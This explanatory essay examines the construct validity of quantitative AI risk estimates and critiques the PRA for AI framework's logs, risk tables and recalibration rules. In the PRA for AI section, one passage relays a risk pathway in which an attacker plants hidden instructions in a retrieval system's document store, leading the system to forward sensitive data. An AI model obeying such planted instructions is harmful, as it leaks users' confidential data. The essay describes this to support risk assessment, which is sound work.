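# Construct validity of quantitative AI risk assessments, and the role of explicit assumptions and critique

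## What construct validity means for an estimate of AI risk

A quantitative AI risk assessment estimates in numbers how likely an AI system is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. Developers and regulators can use the estimate to decide whether to release a system and which safeguards to require. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a number as a measure of an attribute that nobody can observe directly. Psychologists developed the concept in the 1950s for tests of attributes such as anxiety. It also applies to AI risk because most of the harms in question have never happened, so assessors cannot directly compare their estimates with the danger.

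Suppose an assessor reports that a particular system has a one in a thousand chance per year of helping someone shut down a regional power grid. No one can measure that probability directly. A year without such an incident is 99.9% likely if the estimate is right, but it is still 99% likely if the true chance is one in a hundred. If the incident does happen, the assessor can reply that unlikely things sometimes happen. A reader therefore has to ask whether the number measures anything, what it measures if so, and what would count as a reason to believe it.

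### How assessors arrive at the number

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of risk from risk science: the severity of an activity's consequences for something people value, together with the uncertainty about those consequences. In its example of a hiring tool, an outcome is unfair by legal convention if any group's selection rate falls below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Two tools can both have an expected ratio of 0.85, yet the chance of an unfair outcome can be over 60% greater for the tool with the more variable results.

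A risk model is an explicit account of how a hazard leads to harm, with probabilities and magnitudes attached to the steps. For the power grid, the steps might be that someone decides to attack, gets useful help from the AI system, and breaks through the utility's defences. Each such chain of steps is called a risk pathway. The assessor multiplies the probabilities along each pathway, with every probability conditional on the earlier steps, and then adds the results across pathways, which is approximately correct when all the pathways are rare.

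Some of these probabilities can come from observed frequencies, but for most of them assessors have to use subjective probability, which expresses how uncertain a person is given what that person knows. A subjective probability can be a range. In an example from Wilson and colleagues, an evaluator puts the chance that a model produces inaccurate information at between 25% and 50%, which means at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin tosses and at most as likely as getting heads in one toss.

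Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining judgements from experts and combining them, for instance by averaging. The Delphi method does this in rounds. The experts estimate separately, see the group's estimates and reasons, and then revise their own estimates.

### Validation without a criterion

Early in the history of testing, a test counted as valid for whatever it predicted, such as job performance, and the thing predicted was called the criterion (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*). Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, dealt with constructs, attributes for which no criterion is good enough. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, apply the same distinction to AI evaluation. Accuracy on questions from a linear algebra textbook is a criterion because we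 can observe it directly, while mathematical reasoning is a construct. The chance that a chatbot contributes to an unprecedented disaster is therefore a construct, whereas the number of wrong answers it gives in a month is a criterion.

Cronbach and Meehl explain the method with an invented test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an examination. That correlation is enough to show that the test predicts sweating, but not that it measures proneness to anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition instead. The investigator therefore checks what else the scores correlate with. They correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Each finding would settle little alone,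 but together they support the anxiety interpretation, because a theory of anxiety accounts for the correlations that were found and does not predict the ones that were absent.

Cronbach and Meehl call such a theory a nomological network, a system of laws that connects the construct to other constructs and, at some points, to things people can observe. A risk model is roughly this kind of network. It ties the risk of a grid attack to the system's skill, the number of people with access, and the state of the utility's defences, some of which assessors can observe. Cronbach and Meehl held that no one could claim construct validation unless the network made contact with observations and showed "explicit, public steps of inference". They also held that a claim lacks support until other scientists can review the evidence and offer alternative interpretations. Their requirements of explicit inference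 and outside review, now seventy years old, match the proposal that AI risk assessors should write down their assumptions and submit to criticism.

They also saw that when a prediction fails, any link in the network may be at fault. If volunteers with access to an AI system do worse in a mock attack than the risk model implied, the benchmark may have overstated the system's skill, the model may be wrong about how much skill matters, or the mock attack may have been a poor imitation of a real one. Explicit steps help readers identify these possible faults, but not which one occurred.

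Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service brought the older kinds of validity under one concept in 1989 and restated the view in 1995. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* defines validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support an interpretation of a score and the actions people take based on it. Validity is therefore a property of the interpretation, not the instrument. *The argument-based approach to validity* (Hawkins, Sawatzky and colleagues, 2026) takes the same position on health questionnaires. Messick used "score" broadly enough to cover attributes of objects and institutions as well as people, so applying the concept to an AI system extends it only slightly.

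Messick named two main threats to construct validity. Construct under-representation occurs when a measure fails to cover part of its construct, as when a risk model leaves out an important route to harm. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation that comes from something other than the construct. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge written in such difficult prose that poor readers get low marks whatever they know. A risk estimate might similarly vary with who sat on the panel or how someone split up the question.

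Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validation as an argument. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to that framework, distinguishes four inferences, which can also be applied to AI risk. Scoring turns a system's behaviour on some hacking tasks into a mark. Generalisation goes from that mark to performance on similar test tasks. Extrapolation goes from test performance to what real attackers could do with the system against a real utility, and implications go from there to a decision, such as delaying release. The guide advises collecting evidence where the assumptions are most questionable, which for AI risk will usually mean extrapolation. But Burstein and LaFlair (2024), in *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet*, note that the inferences build on one another, so the whole argument fails if an early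 assumption lacks support, however good the evidence for the rest.

Messick was concerned that the list of assumptions in an argument of this sort may be incomplete. His example was Kane's own case of a placement test that sends students to either remedial algebra or calculus. Kane had examined seven assumptions, but none concerned the use of a single total score, which lets students make up for weakness in one algebra skill with strength in another. Messick could spot the gap because Kane had published the list, which is a reason to make assumptions explicit. But Kane, a careful theorist working on a simple test, had still missed an important assumption, and a risk model for an AI system has far more places where one could go unnoticed.

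### Whether there is anything there to measure

*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a much simpler account, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. *Validity and Truth* (Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, 2003) had already distinguished validity from validation, in the same way that truth is distinguished from verification. For example, whether a test measures intelligence is a separate question from how anyone could find out.

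In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) applied this account to HarmBench, an AI safety benchmark that produces a single score from about 400 prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour. They asked whether that score could reflect one attribute, a tendency to refuse harmful requests. They took the responses of 81 models to 398 prompts, held some back, and compared how well different statistical models predicted them. With a single underlying dimension, the best prediction error was 0.322 (lower is better). It fell to 0.258 with separate dimensions for direct requests, requests set inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. The HarmBench score therefore combines several tendencies, at least in this pool of models. If an assessor uses such a score as a key risk indicator, meaning a measurable quantity from which to estimate a parameter of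 a risk model, the estimate will reflect the same combination.

The condition that the attribute must exist is already a problem for risk itself. One can argue that an AI system, together with its users and safeguards, has a real tendency to produce a given harm. Validity then requires that this tendency influence the estimate. A disaster that has not happened cannot cause anything, so the influence has to come through features that make the disaster more likely and also produce evidence assessors can see. Skill at finding software flaws is plausibly one such feature, because it makes an attack easier and also raises test scores, which influence the assessors. Assessors can test for validity in this sense by checking whether the estimate changes as it should, rising if the developer removes a safeguard but staying the same if a different panel assesses the same system.

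Alternatively, one may hold that a probability is only a person's degree of belief. The belief exists and causes the number the assessor writes down, so almost any sincere estimate is valid, but only as a measure of what the assessor thinks. A regulator who wants to know about the system learns little from such an estimate. Borsboom and colleagues found the same problem in classical test theory, the standard statistical treatment of test scores, which defines a person's true score as their expected score on the test. If the construct is simply the true score, every test is a perfect measure of its own construct and of nothing else.

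Wilson and colleagues take a position in between. They hold that risk exists in the world, since nobody can perfectly predict what current AI models will do, but that any description or measurement of it depends on the circumstances in which people made it and is inter-subjective at best. This seems the most workable view for AI risk, and it still requires the judgement to depend on the system and, as far as possible, on nothing else. Borsboom and colleagues describe a similar requirement in latent variable theory, where expected scores on an indicator rise with the underlying attribute and, for a fixed value of that attribute, do not depend systematically on any other variable.

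The disagreement affects what criticism can achieve. On Messick's view, an estimate that survives a serious attempt to refute it can become more valid even if the number stays the same, because there is now more reason to interpret it as intended. For Borsboom and colleagues, the same exercise is validation. It helps people judge whether the estimate measures risk, but it makes the estimate a better measure only if the assessors change the number or how they produce it.

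### The kinds of evidence, in risk terms

Messick divided construct validity into six aspects. The table sets the corresponding evidence for an AI risk estimate beside them.

| Evidence | Messick's aspect | What an assessor would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of scenarios | Content | The risk model contains the important pathways to harm, including those without precedent |
| Correct causal structure | Substantive and structural | Attackers and defences behave as the steps describe, and the arithmetic combines the steps as the world does |
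| Agreement between independent methods | External | Separate teams with different methods and data reach similar figures |
| Insensitivity to procedure | Generalisability | The figure holds up under another panel, wording or division into steps |
| Prediction of outcomes | External | Harms occur about as often as the estimates imply |
| Consequences of use | Consequential | Bad decisions do not trace back to defects in the estimate |

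An assessment with poor coverage may omit a component of risk itself, not just a scenario. Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of fairness in AI hiring tools and found that only one of 21 common metrics could quantify probabilistic uncertainty, and that 75% of results came without any estimate of variability. If risk consists of severity and uncertainty, most of these evaluations leave out uncertainty.

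Errors in causal structure are often errors about how steps depend on each other. If two safeguards each fail one time in ten, an assessor who treats them as independent gets a joint failure rate of one in a hundred. But if the same trick causes all the failures of both, the joint rate is one in ten. Estimating each safeguard's failure rate more carefully would not reveal the mistake.

Agreement between methods is evidence of validity only to the extent that the methods are independent. Two panels that read the same briefing and benchmark results will tend to agree even if the briefing is wrong. Cronbach and Meehl made the related point that successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour support a construct more than successful predictions about similar kinds.

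The number of steps a pathway is divided into can change the risk estimate. Suppose an assessor consistently sets each conditional probability at 90% of its correct value. With three steps, the product is 73% of what it should be. If the same assessor divides the same system's pathway into six steps, it is 53%.

Consequences are the most disputed entry. Cizek's *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* argues that support for what a score means and support for how people use it are incompatible concerns, and should not both be called validity. Messick's claim is narrower than critics sometimes allow. He counts an adverse consequence against validity only when it comes from a defect of the measure, such as an omitted part of the construct. For AI, Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 of the EU AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic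 risk, and that developers of models deemed high-risk take on significantly more obligations. They argue that if the benchmarks do not capture the risk, the classification may become meaningless and give a false sense of security.

### Agreement, calibration and precision

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent assessments of the same thing agree, whether or not they are correct. Suppose five assessors estimate the yearly chance of the grid attack as 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 in a thousand. The mean is 1.0 in a thousand, and every estimate is within 20% of it. A conventional 95% interval for the mean runs from about 0.8 to 1.2 in a thousand.

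Now suppose that all five assessors used the same risk model, in which an outsider misuses the system through its public interface. The model has three steps, each with a probability of about one in ten, so the panel estimates the risk at about one in a thousand. None of the assessors considered that a thief might copy the system and remove its safeguards. If that pathway has a probability of nine in a thousand, the total risk is about ten in a thousand, and the panel's estimate is too low by a factor of ten. Adding a hundred assessors who use the same model would narrow the interval around one in a thousand without moving it closer to ten in a thousand.

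The usual statistics do not detect this. Classical test theory, as Peh and colleagues summarise it, writes an observed score as a true score plus error, X = T + E, and defines reliability as the variance of T divided by the variance of X. If the panel rates many systems and every assessor always leaves out the theft pathway, the omission becomes part of T, because T is only the average score expected from this procedure. Reliability can then still be close to 1.

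Construct validity also differs from calibration. An assessor is well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. If ten of a thousand AI systems cause some harm in a given year, an assessor who gave every system a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which systems are dangerous. The 1% figure is accurate for the whole class, but it doesn't measure the risk from any particular system because it is the same for all of them. Another assessor might rank all thousand systems correctly but give each one twice its proper probability. Those figures would track the construct, though anyone who took them at face value would overstate the danger. Calibration is therefore only part of the evidence that a probability estimate is valid.

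Precision is the narrowness of an estimate. In the grid example, "between one in 10,000 and one in 50" is far less precise than the panel's interval, but it contains the right answer. Extra decimal places or a tight range show how finely the assessors have stated their view, not whether they all forgot a pathway.

### Why rare harms call for something else

Outcomes eventually expose a bad estimate of how likely a common event is, but for rare events the wait is too long. After ten years without a grid attack, the record fits a yearly chance of one in a thousand only about 1.09 times as well as it fits one in a hundred. It takes roughly 330 years without an attack to favour the lower figure by twenty to one. Counting a hundred deployments as a hundred separate trials would seem to shorten the wait, but copies of one system share the same flaws, and developers replace systems within months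 or a few years. Even a good estimate can be hard to test if people act on it, because a high figure can persuade a developer to add safeguards that may prevent the harm.

Other sciences have started from crude measures. Cronbach and Meehl recall that thermometers were first judged against the human sense of hot and cold. The mercury column roughly agreed with that sense but was more regular, and once a theory of heat explained why, the original criterion hardly mattered. An unprecedented AI harm has no such rough criterion to start from. The closest substitute is expert opinion, which is what the assessor is trying to check.

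Messick allowed for cases in which criterion studies are impossible, whether because samples are too small or because the criteria are themselves unreliable. More weight can then fall on the other evidence, provided there is a compelling argument that what remains justifies the interpretation. Explicit assumptions and critique enter at this point as a partial substitute for outcomes, and the researchers behind PRA for AI, a 2025 framework that adapts probabilistic risk assessment from nuclear power and aerospace, argue that they strengthen validity. (Assessors can also test some of the intermediate steps of a risk model before any harm occurs.)

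In the grid example, a critic who reads the written assumption that attackers come only through the public interface may ask about theft. That question would be more useful than a sixth estimate from an assessor who accepts the panel's model, which would be near one in a thousand. Wilson and colleagues similarly argue that an assessment based on weak knowledge because data are scarce can still be considerably better than one with more reliable data but less transparent assumptions and methods.

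The substitute is partial because the critic's figure of nine in a thousand is also a judgement, with no record of outcomes to support it. If the panel replies that theft is a hundred times less likely than that, writing down both sets of reasons will show exactly where they differ but may not resolve the disagreement. A critic with the same training and reading as the panel may never raise theft at all.

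## Assumption logs and recalibration in the PRA for AI framework

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for estimating how much harm a general-purpose AI system could do to society. The procedure adapts probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which engineers use to estimate risk from chains of events and their probabilities. The four authors work at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a non-profit project, and distribute the procedure as a spreadsheet workbook.

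Engineers can often calculate such probabilities from the failure rates of parts such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that this does not work for AI systems, because nobody can divide them into parts with known failure rates and because fine-tuning or a new release can change how they fail. They therefore ask assessors to place each estimate in a broad band instead of giving an exact probability, and to record their reasoning.

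In discussing the framework's limitations, the PRA for AI paper concedes that estimates for unprecedented harms are subjective and hard to validate. It says the framework aims to strengthen construct validity by structuring the reasoning, making assumptions explicit and encouraging "cycles of critique and dialogue", rather than by pursuing spurious precision. That discussion doesn't define construct validity or test the claim, so readers have to judge the claim by the procedure's design and by evidence from similar procedures.

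The PRA for AI framework also puts breadth before depth, on the view that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is better than an excellent answer to the wrong one. In Messick's terms, it treats construct under-representation as a bigger problem than imprecision.

### From a feature of the system to a harm

The assessors first choose one of the workbook's eleven depth settings, which range from a quick pass over broad groups of features to a detailed study of how features interact and how harm spreads. They also set a time frame for every final likelihood, such as one year or five.

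Assessors then work through a taxonomy with four main categories. Capabilities are things the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge covers dangerous subjects such as biochemistry. Affordances are the inputs, connections and surroundings through which the system can act, such as internet access. Impact domains are what can be harmed, from a person's body to public institutions. Considering each item should keep a team from assessing only the dangers that are already widely discussed.

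For each item, the assessors hold the rest of the system fixed, imagine that feature at its highest plausible level, and ask what new harms become possible. They consider harms from competence, where the system succeeds at a harmful task, such as helping an attacker break into a power grid. They also consider harms from incompetence, where it fails at a task people rely on, such as when it runs the grid and misjudges the load. At deeper settings, they add pairs of features, because strong reasoning may be far more dangerous when combined with privileged network access.

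In the grid example from the previous section, five assessors agreed on a risk of about one in a thousand because none of them thought of a thief copying the system. Going through the affordances would have given them a chance to ask who else could get hold of it, though they might still have missed the thief. Wisakanto and colleagues say that the most detailed entries in the taxonomy are only examples, and that assessors must add the hazards that fit their own system. The project's website, PRA for AI, lists the two most detailed levels among the workbook's planned features.

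Next, the assessors turn each threat into a risk pathway. Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that answers questions from a store of documents. The pathway starts from the system's ability to take in outside documents. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, and the system adds it to its store. During a routine query, the system retrieves the planted text, follows the instructions and forwards sensitive data to someone who should not have it. The harm is a breach of confidentiality.

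Assessors can build a pathway forwards, from a feature to its consequences, or backwards, from a harm to the features needed to cause it. Working backwards from mass manipulation of the public, for example, leads to psychological modelling, and then to strong reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour. Comparing the two directions helps check coverage, though less so when the same people do both, because a harm that appears only in the backward analysis points to a gap in the forward one.

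### Steps, bands and risk levels

To estimate how likely a pathway is, the assessors split it into conditional steps. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified formula:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

The vertical bar means "given that". Assessors can add evidence at any step. For example, if testers acting as attackers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, the assessor should consider how closely the test resembled real misuse and record the result as partial evidence for that step, rather than simply entering 0.3.

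The number of attempts also affects likelihood. If an attack has a 1 in 20,000 chance of success per attempt and people make 1,000 attempts in a year, the chance of at least one success is about 4.9%, assuming the attempts are independent. The framework defines likelihood as the chance within the time frame, but the note explaining its likelihood table refers to the chance per attempt. Two assessors who followed different passages would rate this attack three bands apart, even if they agreed on the facts.

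The product determines a Likelihood Level (LL) from 0 to 8. The assessors assign a Harm Severity Level (HSL) from 1 to 6, using scales for deaths, financial damage, environmental damage and several other kinds of harm. The workbook then uses both levels to look up a Risk Level from 0 to 9. The table below lists the levels, with the minimum number of deaths for each severity level.

| Likelihood | Chance within the time frame | HSL-1: 1 death | HSL-2: 20 | HSL-3: 700 | HSL-4: 40,000 | HSL-5: 3.5 million | HSL-6: 500 million |
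|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL-8 | 1 in 10 up to certainty | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| LL-7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| LL-6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| LL-5 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| LL-4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| LL-3 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| LL-2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
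| LL-1 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| LL-0 | Zero to 1 in 1 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The severity thresholds come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers and rounding. The sequence begins 21, 21 × 34 = 714, 714 × 55 = 39,270. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this fast-growing series because harm from AI can cascade from local incidents to global ones. The bands therefore widen with severity, from a factor of 20 at HSL-1 to about 140 at HSL-5.

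Each likelihood band from LL-1 to LL-8 spans a factor of ten. LL-0 runs from zero to one in a trillion, and no level covers the four orders of magnitude between one in a trillion and one in 100 million. An assessor who puts a globally catastrophic outcome at one in a billion therefore has to round. Rounding up to LL-1 gives a Risk Level of 6, while rounding down to LL-0 gives 0. Safety engineers do use probabilities this low. Wisakanto and colleagues mention aviation requirements that put catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour.

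The Risk Levels are also much coarser than the likelihood bands. Level 6 includes outcomes at the bottom of LL-1 and HSL-6, where a 1 in 100 million chance of 500 million deaths comes to 5 expected deaths. It also includes outcomes at the top of LL-5 and HSL-5, where a nearly 1 in 1,000 chance of nearly 500 million deaths comes to almost 500,000. Two systems with the same Risk Level can therefore differ in expected deaths by a factor of nearly 100,000. Broad levels avoid spurious precision, but a reader comparing two systems needs the likelihood and severity behind each level.

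### What the log has to contain

Assessors document every scenario in the workbook's Risk Assessment Entry Log. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that undocumented assumptions make it impossible to check the scope of a safety claim, and they cite Barnett and Thiergart's 2024 argument that developers should declare and justify their assumptions. Wisakanto and colleagues do not link the log's items to particular threats to validity, but most of the connections are fairly clear.

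| What assessors record | Threat it addresses | What a critic can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The features where the pathway starts and its main steps | Construct under-representation | Look for routes that are absent |
| Key assumptions, with justifications | Errors in causal structure | Dispute a specific claim |
| Quality and relevance of the evidence | Poor extrapolation from tests to the world | Ask whether a test resembles real use |
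| Known uncertainties and possible biases | Construct-irrelevant variance | Judge how far the estimate depends on who made it |
| Severity and likelihood levels for the relevant steps | Construct-irrelevant variance | Find the step on which assessors differ |
| The dimensions of society affected | Construct under-representation | Spot kinds of harm with no scenarios |
| Sensitivity of the result to critical assumptions | Spurious precision | Concentrate on the assumptions that matter |
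| Reasons for including interactions or ways that harm spreads | Errors in causal structure | Check for missing or doubled effects |

The log also contains facts about the whole assessment, including the system version, the time frame, the safeguards, and how much access the assessors had. One sample system-level assumption is that the system has no direct internet access. If the developer later connects it to the internet, a reader can see at once that the old estimates no longer apply.

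For a critic with little time, the most useful entry may be the sensitivity analysis, which shows how much the final estimate moves when an assumption or input changes. Suppose that raising the chance of misuse from 0.1 to 0.2 does not change the Risk Level, but dropping the assumption that safeguards work raises it by three. The critic should then focus on the safeguards. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* notes that, in nuclear power, explicit assumptions allowed reviewers to criticise particular data sources and modelling choices.

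None of this reveals assumptions that nobody noticed making. The log comes closest by requiring assessors to explain, before leaving each part of the taxonomy, why they have considered enough scenarios there. The panel in the grid example could have met that requirement sincerely and still missed an assumption. The log also has no item specifically about how the steps of a scenario depend on one another, although assessors are instructed to consider this. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that AI capabilities are probably highly correlated across steps, since a model that is good at writing malware is likely to be good at evading detection too. Wisakanto co-wrote that paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts.

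People outside the team can criticize the log only if someone releases it. Wisakanto and colleagues hope to see public assessments of leading models, with redactions only where details would help people cause harm. That exception seems hard to avoid, but it means outsiders will learn the least about some of the most dangerous pathways.

### Recalibration between assessors

A team of assessors goes through a further stage, dialectic recalibration, which Wisakanto and colleagues adapt from the Delphi method. The assessors first make their estimates independently. Where the estimates diverge significantly, the assessors compare their underlying assumptions and may revise their estimates, but they do not have to agree. The team then takes the highest remaining estimate to prevent underestimation.

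Suppose two assessors consider whether an AI system will help someone cause a blackout that kills at least 700 people within a year (HSL-3).

| Step | Assessor A | Assessor B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system has the necessary skill | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Someone uses it for an attack, given the skill | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| The attack causes the blackout, given the attempt | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |
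| Product | 0.0009 | 0.027 | 30 |
| Likelihood Level | LL-5 | LL-7 | |
| Risk Level | 4 | 6 | |

If the assessors compared only their final figures, they would know only that they disagree by a factor of 30. The log shows that they agree about the system's skill and disagree most about the grid. A wrote that operators can switch to manual control within hours, while B wrote that attackers would destroy transformers, which take months to replace. They also estimated the chance of an attack differently, because A counted only hostile states and B included criminals who want a ransom.

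If A accepts the point about criminals and moves from 0.1 to 0.3, A's estimate becomes 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.0027, which is LL-6 and Risk Level 5. If neither assessor changes their view about the transformers, the team reports B's 0.027 and a Risk Level of 6. The estimates still differ by a factor of ten, but only because of the transformers, and an engineer at the utility could probably help to settle that question. This is the best case for the framework's claim, because the log and the conversation led A to revise an estimate for a reason connected with the risk, and the remaining disagreement is one that people can investigate.

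The procedure has a weakness at the point where the conversation starts, because divergence in the team's risk levels triggers it. Imagine that A estimates 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.02 and B estimates 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1. Both products are 0.009, so both assessors arrive at LL-6. They disagree by a factor of five about how likely an attack is, and by the same factor in the other direction about whether it would work, so at least one of them is badly wrong on each step. The log contains the evidence of this, but the final levels match and nothing obliges anyone to look. A simple remedy would be to compare the estimates for each step as well as the result. (Wisakanto and colleagues also leave open how far apart two estimates must be to count as significantly different.)

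Agreement is a bigger problem when the assessors share a mistake. The five members of the grid panel gave estimates between 0.8 and 1.2 in a thousand. These estimates fall on both sides of a band edge, so the team might hold a recalibration session over a trivial difference, where they would find that they had all made the same assumptions. Without a critic who thinks differently, the discussion would probably make them more confident without correcting the mistake.

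Once assessors have persuaded one another during recalibration, their estimates are no longer independent, so agreement between them does not show that the estimates are reliable. A team that wants to know how much its results depend on the choice of assessors should therefore keep the estimates made before recalibration.

### Taking the highest estimate

Selecting the highest estimate makes underestimation less likely. If five assessors err independently, and each is as likely to be too low as too high, the chance that all five are too low is 1 in 32, or about 3%, compared with 50% for a single assessor. For harms on the scale of a pandemic or a world war, many people would accept some overestimation in exchange for this lower chance of underestimation.

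The exaggeration can be large, however. If the errors are unbiased and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the highest of five estimates is on average about 1.16 orders of magnitude too high. That is a factor of about 14, more than a whole likelihood band. The typical error (the root mean square) is 1.34 orders for the highest estimate, 1.0 for one assessor working alone and 0.45 for the average of the five, so under these assumptions a team that follows the rule is typically less accurate than a single member.

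The bias also grows with team size. It averages 0.56 orders of magnitude (a factor of 3.7) with two assessors and 1.54 orders (a factor of 35) with ten. If two organisations assessed the same system with the same evidence and equally good assessors, the one with the larger team would tend to report more risk. This is construct-irrelevant variance, because team size has no bearing on how dangerous the system is.

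Recalibration should reduce the bias. If comparing assumptions cuts the spread to half an order of magnitude, the bias for five assessors falls to 0.58 orders, or a factor of about 3.8. Wisakanto and colleagues also refer to the highest reasonable estimate, so a team can presumably reject an estimate that lacks a good argument. But the result then depends on what the team considers reasonable, and the paper gives no test for that.

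The rule helps least where the danger of underestimation is greatest. In the grid example, the highest of the five estimates is 1.2 in a thousand, but the true figure, counting theft, is about ten in a thousand, so taking the highest still leaves the team too low by a factor of about eight. The size of the correction depends on how much the assessors disagree, which may have little to do with how much they have all missed.

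The workbook applies a similar rule when it combines scenarios. The report card shows the highest Risk Level for each group of features and for the whole system. Wisakanto and colleagues do this so that an average does not hide the worst pathway. But risks from separate pathways add up, and a maximum does not reflect this. Ten separate pathways with a likelihood of 1 in 2,000 each give a total of about 1 in 200, which is one band above any of them. Readers can also consult the workbook's count of scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, but they cannot simply add those up because the taxonomy allows scenarios to overlap.

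Random error works in the opposite direction. If 20 scenarios are actually equally likely and each estimate has an error of one order of magnitude, the highest estimate will on average be 1.87 orders too high. A more thorough search can therefore raise a system's score even when it finds no worse scenario. The workbook gives every assessment a code showing its depth and whether a team carried it out, so readers can at least compare assessments of the same kind.

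Whether the upward bias matters depends on how the estimate is used. Jackson and colleagues suggest that setting or enforcing a risk threshold may call for conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, whereas a rougher estimate may be enough to decide which safeguards to work on first. They also report a concern raised at the workshop that many current methods give only a lower bound on risk because they cover only some of the scenarios. If so, an upward bias could offset the risk from the missing scenarios, but it would be the right size only by chance.

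Wisakanto and colleagues also suggest that insurers could calculate premiums from the estimates and that policymakers could weigh expected losses against a system's benefits. An insurer who based premiums on a figure 14 times too high would charge far too much. On Messick's view of validity, the same number could be defensible as a cautious bound but invalid as a best estimate. A team could serve both purposes by reporting the highest estimate for decisions about thresholds and listing every assessor's final figure beside it.

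### Anchors, incentives and effort

Wisakanto and colleagues warn that assessors may anchor on the workbook's categories and its many examples, so that their judgements drift towards them. For a system's reasoning ability, one example of the lowest severity is a new kind of scam that steals about $20 million in total. Such examples give assessors a common scale, which should reduce the variation between them, but may also narrow the range of harms they imagine. If so, the estimates would not diverge, because the whole team reads the same examples, and nobody would have to compare assumptions.

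Some of the examples that the PRA for AI framework gives for its likelihood bands are wrong. Seven heads in a row has a chance of 1 in 128, but it illustrates LL-7, whose lower limit is 1 in 100. Rolling a pair of sixes three times running has a chance of 1 in 46,656, which belongs in LL-4, but it illustrates LL-6. Two poker hands are swapped: a straight flush (about 1 in 65,000) illustrates LL-5 and four of a kind (about 1 in 4,200) illustrates LL-4. An assessor who thought an attack about as likely as three double sixes, and chose the band from the example, would overstate its likelihood by a factor of at least 46. Checking the band's numerical limits would reveal the mistake, but people use examples when the numbers mean little to them. Anyone with a calculator can find these errors because the table is public, which is a small point in favour of writing things down.

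To address bias, *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (2026) instead proposes replacing subjective estimates of likelihood and impact with specific criteria that people can observe in an organisation, partly because organisations tend to underestimate risks. Assessors would presumably agree more often about things they can observe. But such criteria would be hard to extend to the dangers that most concern Wisakanto and colleagues, because those dangers have produced little to observe so far.

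The log can only partly address the threat from bad incentives. Wisakanto and colleagues say that assessors must be competent, honest and free of conflicting incentives, and that bad incentives could systematically degrade the results. A developer that wants to release a system has a reason to prefer low estimates. Taking the highest estimate helps, because the majority cannot outvote a single worried assessor. To get a low result, the developer would have to choose a team without such a person, or have colleagues press that person to lower their estimate during recalibration. But the rule also lets one assessor who wants to delay a release set the result, if the others accept the argument as reasonable. The log lists the assessors' names, roles and organisations, which may reveal some conflicts, but its fields for the assessment as a whole do not include who paid for it or who chose the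 team.

Wisakanto and colleagues say that the procedure also needs specialists from several fields and may demand too much of organisations with few resources or little time. Developers of closed systems may refuse to share details of the architecture or training. The least demanding option is a single assessor, which the workbook permits, although Wisakanto and colleagues strongly recommend a team. One person can fill in the log but has nobody to recalibrate with, so the assumptions are recorded without being critiqued.

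### Evidence on reliability

Wisakanto and colleagues say that Risk Levels for unprecedented events may not be perfectly reproducible. *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, on the project's website, lists inconsistent assessments as a possible weakness but also says that explicit assumptions improve reliability and reproducibility. It gives no measurements to support either statement. Written assumptions help people find out why two assessments differ, as the blackout example showed, but whether they make assessments differ less is an empirical question. They could make assessments differ more if each team wrote down a different set and reasoned faithfully from it.

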